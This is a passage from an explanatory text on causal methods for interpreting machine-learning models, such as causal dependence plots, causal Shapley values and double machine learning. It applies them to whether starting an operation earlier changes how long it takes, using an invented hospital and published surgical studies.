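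To show total effects for several features, the analyst can draw the diagram, choose a set of columns for each feature, and train a separate model on each set. In this hospital, the model for complexity would leave out the start time. One model would be enough for all the plots if no column influenced another, but this is rarely true of a real table.

### Causal dependence plots

Another approach keeps the original model and adds a second model of how the features affect one another, which Loftus and colleagues call an explanatory causal model. It consists of a diagram, plus an equation for each feature that others influence. When the analyst changes one feature, the equations determine how the others would change, so the plot doesn't have to hold them fixed.

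The equations behind their simulated schools, where P is parental income, F is funding and S is graduates' salaries, are

F = 2P³ + noise,  S = F − P² + noise.

To draw a total dependence plot for income, the program does the following:

1. Take one row and work out its noise. If income is 1 and funding is 2.1, the equation gives 2, so the noise is 0.1.
2. Set income to a new value, such as 0.5, and recalculate funding with the same noise. Funding becomes 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35.
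3. Give the prediction model the new income and the new funding, and record its prediction.
4. Do this for every row and every value on the grid, then average the predictions at each value.

The direct version resets every feature downstream of income to its recorded value before making the prediction. An ICE plot does the same, and the average of its curves is the PDP. Loftus and colleagues prove that the direct version and the PDP coincide whatever diagram the analyst supplies, so a PDP always shows a direct causal effect on the prediction. An indirect version changes funding as the new income would, but gives the model the old income.

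The total and direct versions can slope in opposite directions. If a model had learned the salary equation perfectly, raising income from 0.5 to 1 would lower its prediction by 0.75 with funding fixed, but raise it by 1 if funding changed in response. The random forest that Loftus and colleagues trained had a steep total dependence plot for income, but its PDP was nearly flat for incomes below 1. Its ALE and SHAP plots looked like the PDP because neither method changes funding when income changes.

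A reversal also occurred with real measurements of protein and fat levels in human cells. Biologists have published a diagram of how these proteins and fats influence each other. A neural network predicted the level of one protein from the rest. Its prediction increased when the level of an enzyme called PKA rose and the features PKA influences changed in response, but the PDP, ALE and SHAP plots for the same network showed a decrease.

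### An effect on the prediction

These plots show causal effects on the model's output, not on the real outcome. Loftus and colleagues call this the most important limitation of their result about PDPs, and it also applies to total dependence plots. In the invented hospital, start time influences no other feature, so the start-time model's total dependence plot falls by 72 minutes from early to late starts, as its PDP does. But starting an operation later doesn't shorten it.

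The effect on the prediction is still worth knowing when people act on the prediction. A causal dependence plot can show the influence of a variable that the predictive model has no column for, as long as the causal model includes it. In the invented hospital, complex operations start early 80 per cent of the time and simple ones 20 per cent of the time. Changing an operation from simple to complex would therefore raise the start-time model's average prediction from 98.4 minutes to 141.6. The 43-minute difference is well short of the true effect of 120 minutes, but it shows that complexity influences the model's predictions even without its own column. An auditor could use the same method to look for the influence of ethnicity on a lender's model that leaves it out.

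An effect on the prediction can be read as an effect on the outcome only if the model also responds to its inputs as the outcome does. Loftus and colleagues simulated data in which a feature X influences two others, M₁ and M₂, and all three influence the outcome. Even with the correct causal model, the plots for an unsuitable linear regression described the regression accurately but did not resemble the true relationship.

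They also combined a good prediction model with a wrong causal model, in which M₁ influences X instead of the reverse, and got misleading plots. The simulation's equations show how much damage this one arrow can do. The average outcome depends on X as

(1/4)X⁶ + (1/16)X⁶ − (1/2)X²,

plus a constant. The terms come from M₁, M₂ and X itself. Raising X from 0 to 1.5 increases the outcome by about 2.4. With the arrow reversed, the program leaves M₁ unchanged and the first term disappears, so the plot shows a decrease of about 0.4.

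When the diagram is uncertain, the analyst can draw the plot for each plausible version. Loftus and colleagues did this with breast tumour data, using an algorithm to find the diagram. The algorithm could not determine whether uniformity of cell size influences uniformity of cell shape or the reverse. They tried the arrow in each direction and no arrow, and the total dependence plot for cell shape changed noticeably. The spread between such plots is not a confidence interval, because the true diagram may not be among those tried.

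### Causal Shapley values

SHAP values can take account of a diagram in a similar way. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Tom Heskes and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the expected prediction when only the features in the set A are known:

v(A) = E[f(X) | do(X_A = x_A)].

The unknown features respond to the known ones only along the arrows of the diagram. The interventional version does not use these arrows, while the conditional version also uses correlations that run against them.

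In the correct diagram for the invented hospital, setting an early start doesn't change the chance that an operation is complex. For an early complex operation and the model 60 + 120C, the causal values are therefore 60 minutes for complexity and 0 for the start time, the same as the interventional values. If the analyst drew the arrow the wrong way round, the causal values would be 42 and 18 minutes, the same as the conditional values, and the start-time plot would again show the false 36-minute step.

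Heskes and colleagues worked out a general case with two correlated features and a model that uses only the second, f = βx₂. Both features have mean zero, and the mean of X₂ among cases with X₁ = x₁ is αx₁. The table gives the contribution of X₁, the feature the model doesn't use.

| How the features are related | Interventional | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ influences X₂ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |
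| X₂ influences X₁ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| Something else influences both | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| Each influences the other | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |

All four rows can have the same data, so only the causal version depends on the diagram. The causal version also splits each contribution into a direct part, which comes from entering the feature's own value into the model, and an indirect part, which comes from the resulting shift in other features. Here, the contribution of X₁ is entirely indirect.

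The method requires the user to put the features into groups in causal order, and to say whether correlations within a group come from a hidden common cause or from the features influencing each other. It doesn't need a complete diagram. In a test on bicycle rentals in Washington, the order was the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. Compared with the interventional values, the causal values gave much more credit to the season and less to temperature.

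The difference was clearest for two days at about 13°C, one in October 2012 and one in December, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, in nearly the same way. The causal values differed between the days, since 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal explanation seems more natural, but the test has no correct answer to compare it with, and Heskes and colleagues leave it to later studies to test whether users benefit.

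The paper also compares causal Shapley values with asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Asymmetric values can change a lot when the causal graph gains an arrow that represents no actual influence. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes". When it returns 1, each feature gets a contribution of ¼. If we add an arrow from the first feature to the second, even though the first has no influence on the second, the asymmetric contributions become 0 and ½, while the causal ones stay at ¼ each.

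Even with a correct diagram, causal Shapley values may not match people's idea of what caused a particular outcome. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues imagine a bank that normally checks credit only for male applicants (*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, 2026). Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without checking it. Her gender and credit don't influence each other, so the causal Shapley values equal the ordinary ones. Both attribute 17 percentage points of her rejection risk to her credit and 11 to her gender.

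Urbaniak and colleagues consider this SHAP ranking wrong and propose a method that puts gender first. Their ranking is better for explaining why the bank turned Alice down, but the SHAP ranking is better for identifying what would have helped her most. In their version of the example with some randomness, good credit would raise her chance of a loan from 0 to 18 per cent, while being a man with bad credit would raise it only to 4.5 per cent.

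### Learning the diagram from data

Many analysts don't have a causal diagram. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates one from the table with the PC algorithm. The algorithm first links every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two are independent once it accounts for some of the others. It uses the pattern of remaining links to direct as many arrows as it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each effect.

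Causal SHAP fills in unknown features by following the arrows in the causal graph, as causal Shapley values do. It then multiplies each feature's contribution by that feature's share of the total estimated effect on the outcome, and rescales the results so they still add up to the prediction.

Ng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated patients. Smoking and stress raised both coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer, but coffee had no effect on the risk. The algorithm found the correct diagram, and Causal SHAP gave coffee a contribution of zero, compared with 1.95 in a standard version of SHAP. Causal SHAP gave smoking 5.35, close to the reference value of 5.22. In a simulation of heart disease, it again came closest to the reference values of the six methods, but it gave sleep a contribution of 2.24, compared with a reference value of 3.64.

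The reference values came from applying SHAP without the coffee column, and Causal SHAP gives zero to any feature that has no causal path to the outcome, even if the model relies on it. The zero for coffee therefore hides something that a person checking the model for faults would want to know, which is that the prediction changes when a patient drinks more coffee. Causal SHAP mixes how the model uses a feature with how the feature affects the outcome, and its values don't fully describe either.

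The tests on real patients are weaker evidence. Ng and colleagues ranked the features with each method, added them to a random forest in ranked order, highest first, and measured how well it separated patients with and without a disease. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP had an average AUC of 0.8594 and the next best method 0.8589. For colorectal cancer, the figures were 0.6271 and 0.6263. These gaps are far smaller than the variation of about 0.02 between repeated runs. A good proxy would also score well on this test, because the test measures only how much features help prediction.

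Ng and colleagues did not test how errors in the diagram affect the values, and the PC algorithm assumes that no hidden variable influences the data. Removing the complexity column from the invented hospital's data breaks this assumption. No remaining column accounts for the correlation between start time and duration, so the algorithm keeps the link between them. It cannot find the direction of a single link, but an analyst would naturally point the arrow from start time to duration, since the start comes first. Causal SHAP would then attribute 36 extra minutes to an early start, as ordinary SHAP does.

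## How could a hospital find out whether moving an operation changes its length?

The hospital first has to decide exactly what it would change. Take a patient who needs a knee replacement. Let Y(7:30) be the length of the operation if a particular team begins it at 7:30, and Y(13:00) its length if the same team begins the same procedure on the same patient at 13:00. The effect of the earlier start is

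Y(7:30) − Y(13:00).

The hospital can estimate only the average of this difference over many operations.

Keeping the team the same leaves out one possible effect of the move. If the nurses change shift at 14:00, an operation that begins at 13:00 may end with different staff. A planner who wants to know the full effect of the move should let the staff change as they normally would.

The planner also has to consider which operation takes the free early slot. Suppose an early start really does add ten minutes in the invented hospital, so that

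duration = 60 + 120C + 10S.

The 100 operations then take 12,500 minutes in any order, because 50 of them always start early. Reordering saves time only if the effect differs between kinds of operation. If an early start added 20 minutes to complex operations and nothing to simple ones, moving the 40 early complex operations to late slots would save 800 minutes. The average effect would still be ten minutes, so the hospital needs a separate estimate for each kind.

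### What differs between early and late operations

The procedure, its planned duration, the surgeon, the urgency and the patient's condition can affect both when an operation starts and how long it takes. *Influence of the Surgeon’s First Operation of the Day on Patient Outcomes* (Dagnino, Polazzi and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,979 planned operations by 44 surgeons in France. A surgeon's first operation of the day lasted 124.6 minutes on average, and later ones 72.3. But 64 per cent of the heart and chest operations were first of the day, compared with 42 per cent of the orthopaedic, urological and gynaecological ones.

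Patients having the same broad kind of surgery can differ too. *Daytime variation of in-hospital mortality and low cardiac output syndrome* covers 16,534 children's heart operations. Morning operations averaged 165 minutes and afternoon operations 139. In the morning group, 12.6 per cent of the children had already had heart surgery, compared with 5.1 per cent in the afternoon group.

Urgent cases can skew the comparison the other way. *Circadian rhythm and daytime variation do not affect intraoperative bacterial sternal contamination* reports that emergencies made up 17.9 per cent of afternoon heart operations and 5.0 per cent of morning ones. Scheduling habits also vary. *Allocating operating room time in orthopaedic trauma* cites a survey in which eye surgeons tended to schedule their simplest cases first.

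Start time could itself affect how long an operation takes, through tiredness, staffing or pressure to finish. The evidence on tiredness is mixed. *Impact of surgeon work duration prior to distal pancreatectomy on perioperative outcomes* cites studies in which doctors found fewer growths during afternoon colonoscopies, but also studies of pancreas, liver and bowel surgery in which start time made no measurable difference to patients' outcomes.

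*Adaptive Server Behavior to Schedule Deviations and Its Consequences* (Jin, Ding and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence on pressure to finish. It compares planned and actual times for 7,868 operations at a Canadian children's hospital. When an operation began 23 minutes late, the team finished it almost four minutes faster, or 5.6 per cent of the median duration. When it began 16 minutes early, the team took seven minutes longer, or 10.5 per cent. Staff at this hospital work overtime to avoid cancelling operations, and a team that finishes early may get an extra case without extra pay.

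Tiredness, handovers and time pressure are mediators, so an analyst who wants the total effect should not adjust for columns such as the hours the surgeon had already worked that day.

### When only short operations may start late

Planners at the Canadian hospital fit each list of operations into a shift of about eight hours, which usually ends between 15:15 and 15:45. A three-hour operation would not fit if it began at 14:00. Late operations are therefore likely to be short even if the time of day has no effect on their length.

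This can happen within a single procedure. Suppose a hospital does 100 knee replacements, 50 easy ones that take 60 minutes each and 50 difficult ones that take 120. It starts a knee replacement late only if the surgeon expects it to be easy, and 30 of the easy ones get late slots. The late operations average 60 minutes, while the early ones, 20 easy and 50 difficult, average 103. Adjusting for the procedure would not remove this misleading 43-minute gap, because every operation is a knee replacement.

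Adjusting for the surgeon's expectation would remove it, but only for the easy knees, because no difficult knee replacement began late.

Cancellations can cause the same problem on the day. If a list runs late and the hospital cancels the last operation only when it looks long, the records will have no durations for the late operations that were expected to be long. An analysis of completed operations would then underestimate how long operations take when they start late.

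### Double machine learning

If the table contains all the confounders, double machine learning is one way to adjust for them. It uses two prediction models to remove what the confounders explain, and then looks for a relationship in what is left. Dillon and colleagues describe three steps, which for start time are:

1. Train a model to predict the start time from the confounders, and subtract its prediction from the actual start time.
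2. Train a model to predict the duration from the same confounders, and subtract its prediction from the actual duration.
3. Fit a line that predicts the remaining duration from the remaining start time. Its slope is the estimated effect.

Residuals are the differences left after the first two steps. In the invented hospital with the new rule, complexity is the only confounder. The first model predicts the chance of an early start, which is 0.8 for complex operations and 0.2 for simple ones. The second predicts the average duration, which is 188 minutes for complex operations and 62 for simple ones.

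| Operation | Number | Actual S | Residual of S | Duration | Residual of duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early complex | 40 | 1 | 0.2 | 190 | 2 |
| Early simple | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 70 | 8 |
| Late complex | 10 | 0 | −0.8 | 180 | −8 |
| Late simple | 40 | 0 | −0.2 | 60 | −2 |

The duration residual is ten times the start-time residual in every row. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products of the two residuals divided by the sum of the squared start-time residuals:

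160 / 16 = 10 minutes.

The true effect is 10 minutes. The plain comparison gives 166 − 84 = 82 minutes because it also includes the 72 minutes that come from complexity.

The slope depends on how well the two models capture the confounding. With the exact start-time predictions above, the slope would be 10 even if the second model predicted 125 minutes for every operation. If each model captured only half the difference between complex and simple operations, the slope would be about 35.

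The method also needs overlap. If every complex operation started early and every simple one late, all the start-time residuals would be zero and there would be no slope to calculate.

Dillon and colleagues used the method on advertising in their simulated subscription data, controlling for the other seven columns. The P-value was 0.85, which means that if advertising had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about 85 per cent of the time.

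A high P-value does not prove that the effect is zero, and these data were not very informative. Among customers with the same usage and last upgrade, advertising in the simulation could vary by at most 0.045 above or below its average, on a scale that runs to almost 3.

The method failed on discounts because the table had no column for the customer's need. Customers whose discounts were larger than predicted from the recorded columns were still likely to have a low need. If the complexity column were removed from the hospital's table, both models could predict only the overall averages, 0.5 and 125 minutes, and the estimated effect would again be 82 minutes.

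### What studies of real operations have found

Most studies of timing and duration compare existing records and adjust them to varying degrees. *The Impact of Surgical Scheduling on Outcomes in Lumbar Laminectomy* adjusts for age, spinal level, surgeon and the use of a particular surgical system. The median length was seven minutes longer for operations that began between 11:01 and 13:00 than for those that began between 7:01 and 9:00 (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 12.6 minutes). It was also seven minutes longer for afternoon operations than for morning ones, but the interval for that difference included zero.

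*The impact of timing on outcomes in appendicectomy* pools studies of 39,497 patients who had their appendix removed. The average operation took 64.0 minutes by day, 62.0 in the evening and 57.4 at night, but the differences were not statistically significant. Planners have less freedom to choose the time of an urgent operation like this one, which should reduce confounding. But the sickest patients may still go first, and different surgeons may work at night.

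Studies of a surgeon's workload have an additional problem because the length of operations can affect how many the surgeon performs. *Predicting Surgery Duration from a New Perspective* (2017) reports that chest operations were shorter on days when the surgeon performed more of them. Practice or time pressure may have made the surgeon faster, but the surgeon may also have fit more operations into those days because they were short.

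In the largest study of case order, *Operating list composition and surgical performance* (2018), Pike, Mushtaq and colleagues analysed 255,757 procedures at 38 private hospitals in the UK. They estimated that each later position on a surgeon's list shortened an operation by 0.39 per cent, and each repetition of the same procedure by another 0.98 per cent. Switching to a different procedure lengthened it by 6.48 per cent.

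Pike and colleagues then matched 48,632 pairs of patients with the same procedure, age group and general health rating. In each pair, one patient was the surgeon's first case of that procedure that day and the other was a second case. The second cases were 6.18 per cent shorter, or almost four minutes in an hour-long operation.

They call operating lists a natural experiment, meaning that events outside the researchers' control created a useful comparison. But surgeons choose the order of their lists, and the matching did not require both patients to have the same surgeon. The second hernia repairs all come from surgeons who did at least two that day, whereas a first repair may come from a surgeon who did only one. Surgeons who do several in a day are probably faster at them, so differences between surgeons may explain some of the 6 per cent. Comparing first and second repairs by the same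 surgeon would address this.

Dagnino and colleagues show how much adjustment can matter, although their adjusted results concern complications, not duration. Serious complications followed 20.7 per cent of first operations and 12.5 per cent of later ones, a reduction of 40 per cent. Adjusting for the patient's risk before surgery and for the surgeon shrank the reduction to 15 per cent. The researchers suggest that surgeons may need to warm up, but warn that they may also start with their hardest cases. The extra risk did not appear in the first operation of lists that began after noon, which is hard to explain if lack of a warm-up is the only cause.

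### A search for causes in 23,293 operations

*Surgery duration* (Babayoff, Shehory and colleagues, 2022) combined prediction with an explicit causal analysis. The data covered eight common types of operation at a Tel Aviv hospital from 2010 to 2020. A boosted-tree model predicted the operations' durations with an average error of 14.9 minutes.

The causal analysis treated each of more than 40 features in turn as the possible cause and used all the others as controls. It estimated average effects with methods built from decision trees, including a version of double machine learning. The estimated effect of time slot was −3.8 minutes, the eighth largest in magnitude. The largest was −15 minutes, for the type of operation.

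These numbers are hard to interpret. The time-slot column has four values (7 to 9 am, 9 am to noon, noon to 5 pm, and night), and Babayoff and colleagues do not state which slots their single figure compares. The type of operation has eight values, and a manager cannot change a gallbladder removal into a hernia repair. There is also little overlap between types, because the controls include codes for the procedures performed, and few gallbladder removals can have the codes of a hernia repair.

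Controlling for every other feature adjusts for some confounders, but also for some consequences of the feature under study. The number of nurses and the anaesthetist's experience may depend on the time slot, so holding them fixed removes any effect the time slot has through staffing. The features also don't include the surgeon's own estimate of the duration. If planners gave the early slots to gallbladder removals that looked unusually difficult, the analysis might be unable to adjust for this.

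Some of the estimates suggest that confounding remains. For example, one estimate is that alcohol use disorder shortens an operation by 6.7 minutes. Perhaps these patients have simpler operations in a way the table does not record. With more than 40 features and a 5 per cent threshold for significance, we would also expect about two false positives even if no feature had an effect.

Babayoff and colleagues conclude that managers can use the causal relationships to control how long operations take. They suggest estimating the effect of a change, such as a different surgical team size, by changing that feature in a prediction model. This shows how the model's prediction changes, but a significant causal estimate for the feature does not guarantee that the model has learned the right effect. They also report that SHAP and the causal estimates agree about the direction of effects, but both come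 from the same table, so the same missing confounder could bias both. Their list of limitations does not mention unrecorded confounding.

The study better supports the narrower conclusion that importance for prediction is a poor guide to causes. Only four of the ten features with the highest SHAP importance had a significant effect in the causal analysis, even under its generous assumptions.

### Delays and changes of policy

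A hospital does not need a complete list of confounders if something unrelated to an operation's difficulty changes its start time. For example, an urgent case may take over a room and push the planned operation to the afternoon. If urgent cases arrive at random, the hospital can compare the lengths of operations planned for early slots on mornings with and without an urgent arrival.

In the invented hospital, 80 per cent of the operations in both groups would be complex. With the ten-minute effect, the delayed operations would average 156 minutes and the others 166, so the difference would match the true effect. But if the hospital cancelled half of the complex operations that it would otherwise delay, the remaining delayed operations would average 140 minutes, and the apparent effect would grow to 26 minutes. Letting managers choose which planned operation to delay could create a similar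 error.

Even without cancellations, this design measures the effect of an unexpected delay. The team may hurry, as Jin and colleagues found, or may be tired from the urgent case. An operation originally planned for 13:00 could take longer than one postponed until then. Jin and colleagues excluded urgent cases and the operations they disrupted from their main analysis.

Comparing durations before and after a change in scheduling policy comes closer to answering the planner's question. Suppose the invented hospital switches from putting most complex operations first to putting most simple ones first. The share of complex operations that start early falls from 80 to 20 per cent, and their average duration falls from 188 to 182 minutes. More simple operations now start early, and their average duration rises from 62 to 68 minutes. Dividing each six-minute change by the change in the share, 0.6,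 gives the true effect: starting early adds ten minutes. This works even if planners have information about individual patients that isn't in the table, provided that the mix of patients within each type of operation stays the same.

Other things may change at the same time. If new equipment makes every operation three minutes shorter, the changes become −9 minutes for complex operations and +3 for simple ones. The difference between them is still −12, and dividing it by the difference in the shares, −1.2, gives ten minutes again. Researchers call this a difference-in-differences design. It fails if the equipment helps only with complex operations, or if the new policy also changes who performs them.

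The hospital could also compare operations on either side of a strict limit on late starts. If it allows late starts only for operations planned to last up to 90 minutes, it can compare those planned at 88 minutes with those planned at 92. The two groups should be much alike, except that some of the first group start late. Dillon and colleagues recommend this approach, called regression discontinuity, when there is a sharp cut-off. The result applies only to operations near the limit, and it would be unreliable if surgeons lowered their estimates to get a late slot.

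### Drawing the order at random

Random assignment is the most reliable option. When a surgeon has two similar operations on the same day, the hospital could draw lots to decide which goes first. Over many pairs, the patients who went first and those who went second would be alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded.

Researchers have already assigned surgery times at random for other purposes. *Effects of surgery start time on postoperative cortisol, inflammatory cytokines* used a computer-generated list to assign 48 hip patients to begin anaesthesia at 8 am or between 1 and 2 pm. *Impact of the Circadian Rhythm and Seasonal Changes* describes a trial by Montaigne and colleagues in which 88 heart patients had surgery in the morning or afternoon. The hip trial was mainly about stress hormones and inflammation, and the heart trial was about heart injury, but both show that a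 hospital can randomise start times.

A trial of operation length would need more patients. The length of laparoscopic hernia repairs in the Tel Aviv data had a standard deviation of 26.8 minutes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-minute effect at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, a hospital would need about 113 repairs in each group. For a five-minute effect, it would need about 450 in each. With 48 patients split evenly, it could reliably detect only effects of about 22 minutes or more.

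Surgeons may also overrule the draw. The hospital should still compare patients by the place they drew, because comparing them by actual order would mix the effect of order with the surgeons' reasons for switching. If surgeons reversed the order in 20 per cent of pairs, a true effect of ten minutes would appear as 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 minutes. The draw raised the chance of going first from 0.2 to 0.8, so dividing the 6 minutes by the difference, 0.6, recovers the ten minutes if the effect is the same for every patient.

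Randomizing the order of operations within a list measures the effect of going first instead of second, which mixes the effect of the time of day with any warm-up from the first operation. To separate them, the hospital could randomly assign whole lists to the morning or the afternoon and compare the lengths of the first operations. Either trial would include only operations that the hospital is willing to do at both times, so a planner could not use a result for hernia repairs to predict how starting a six-hour heart operation at 13:00 would change its length.
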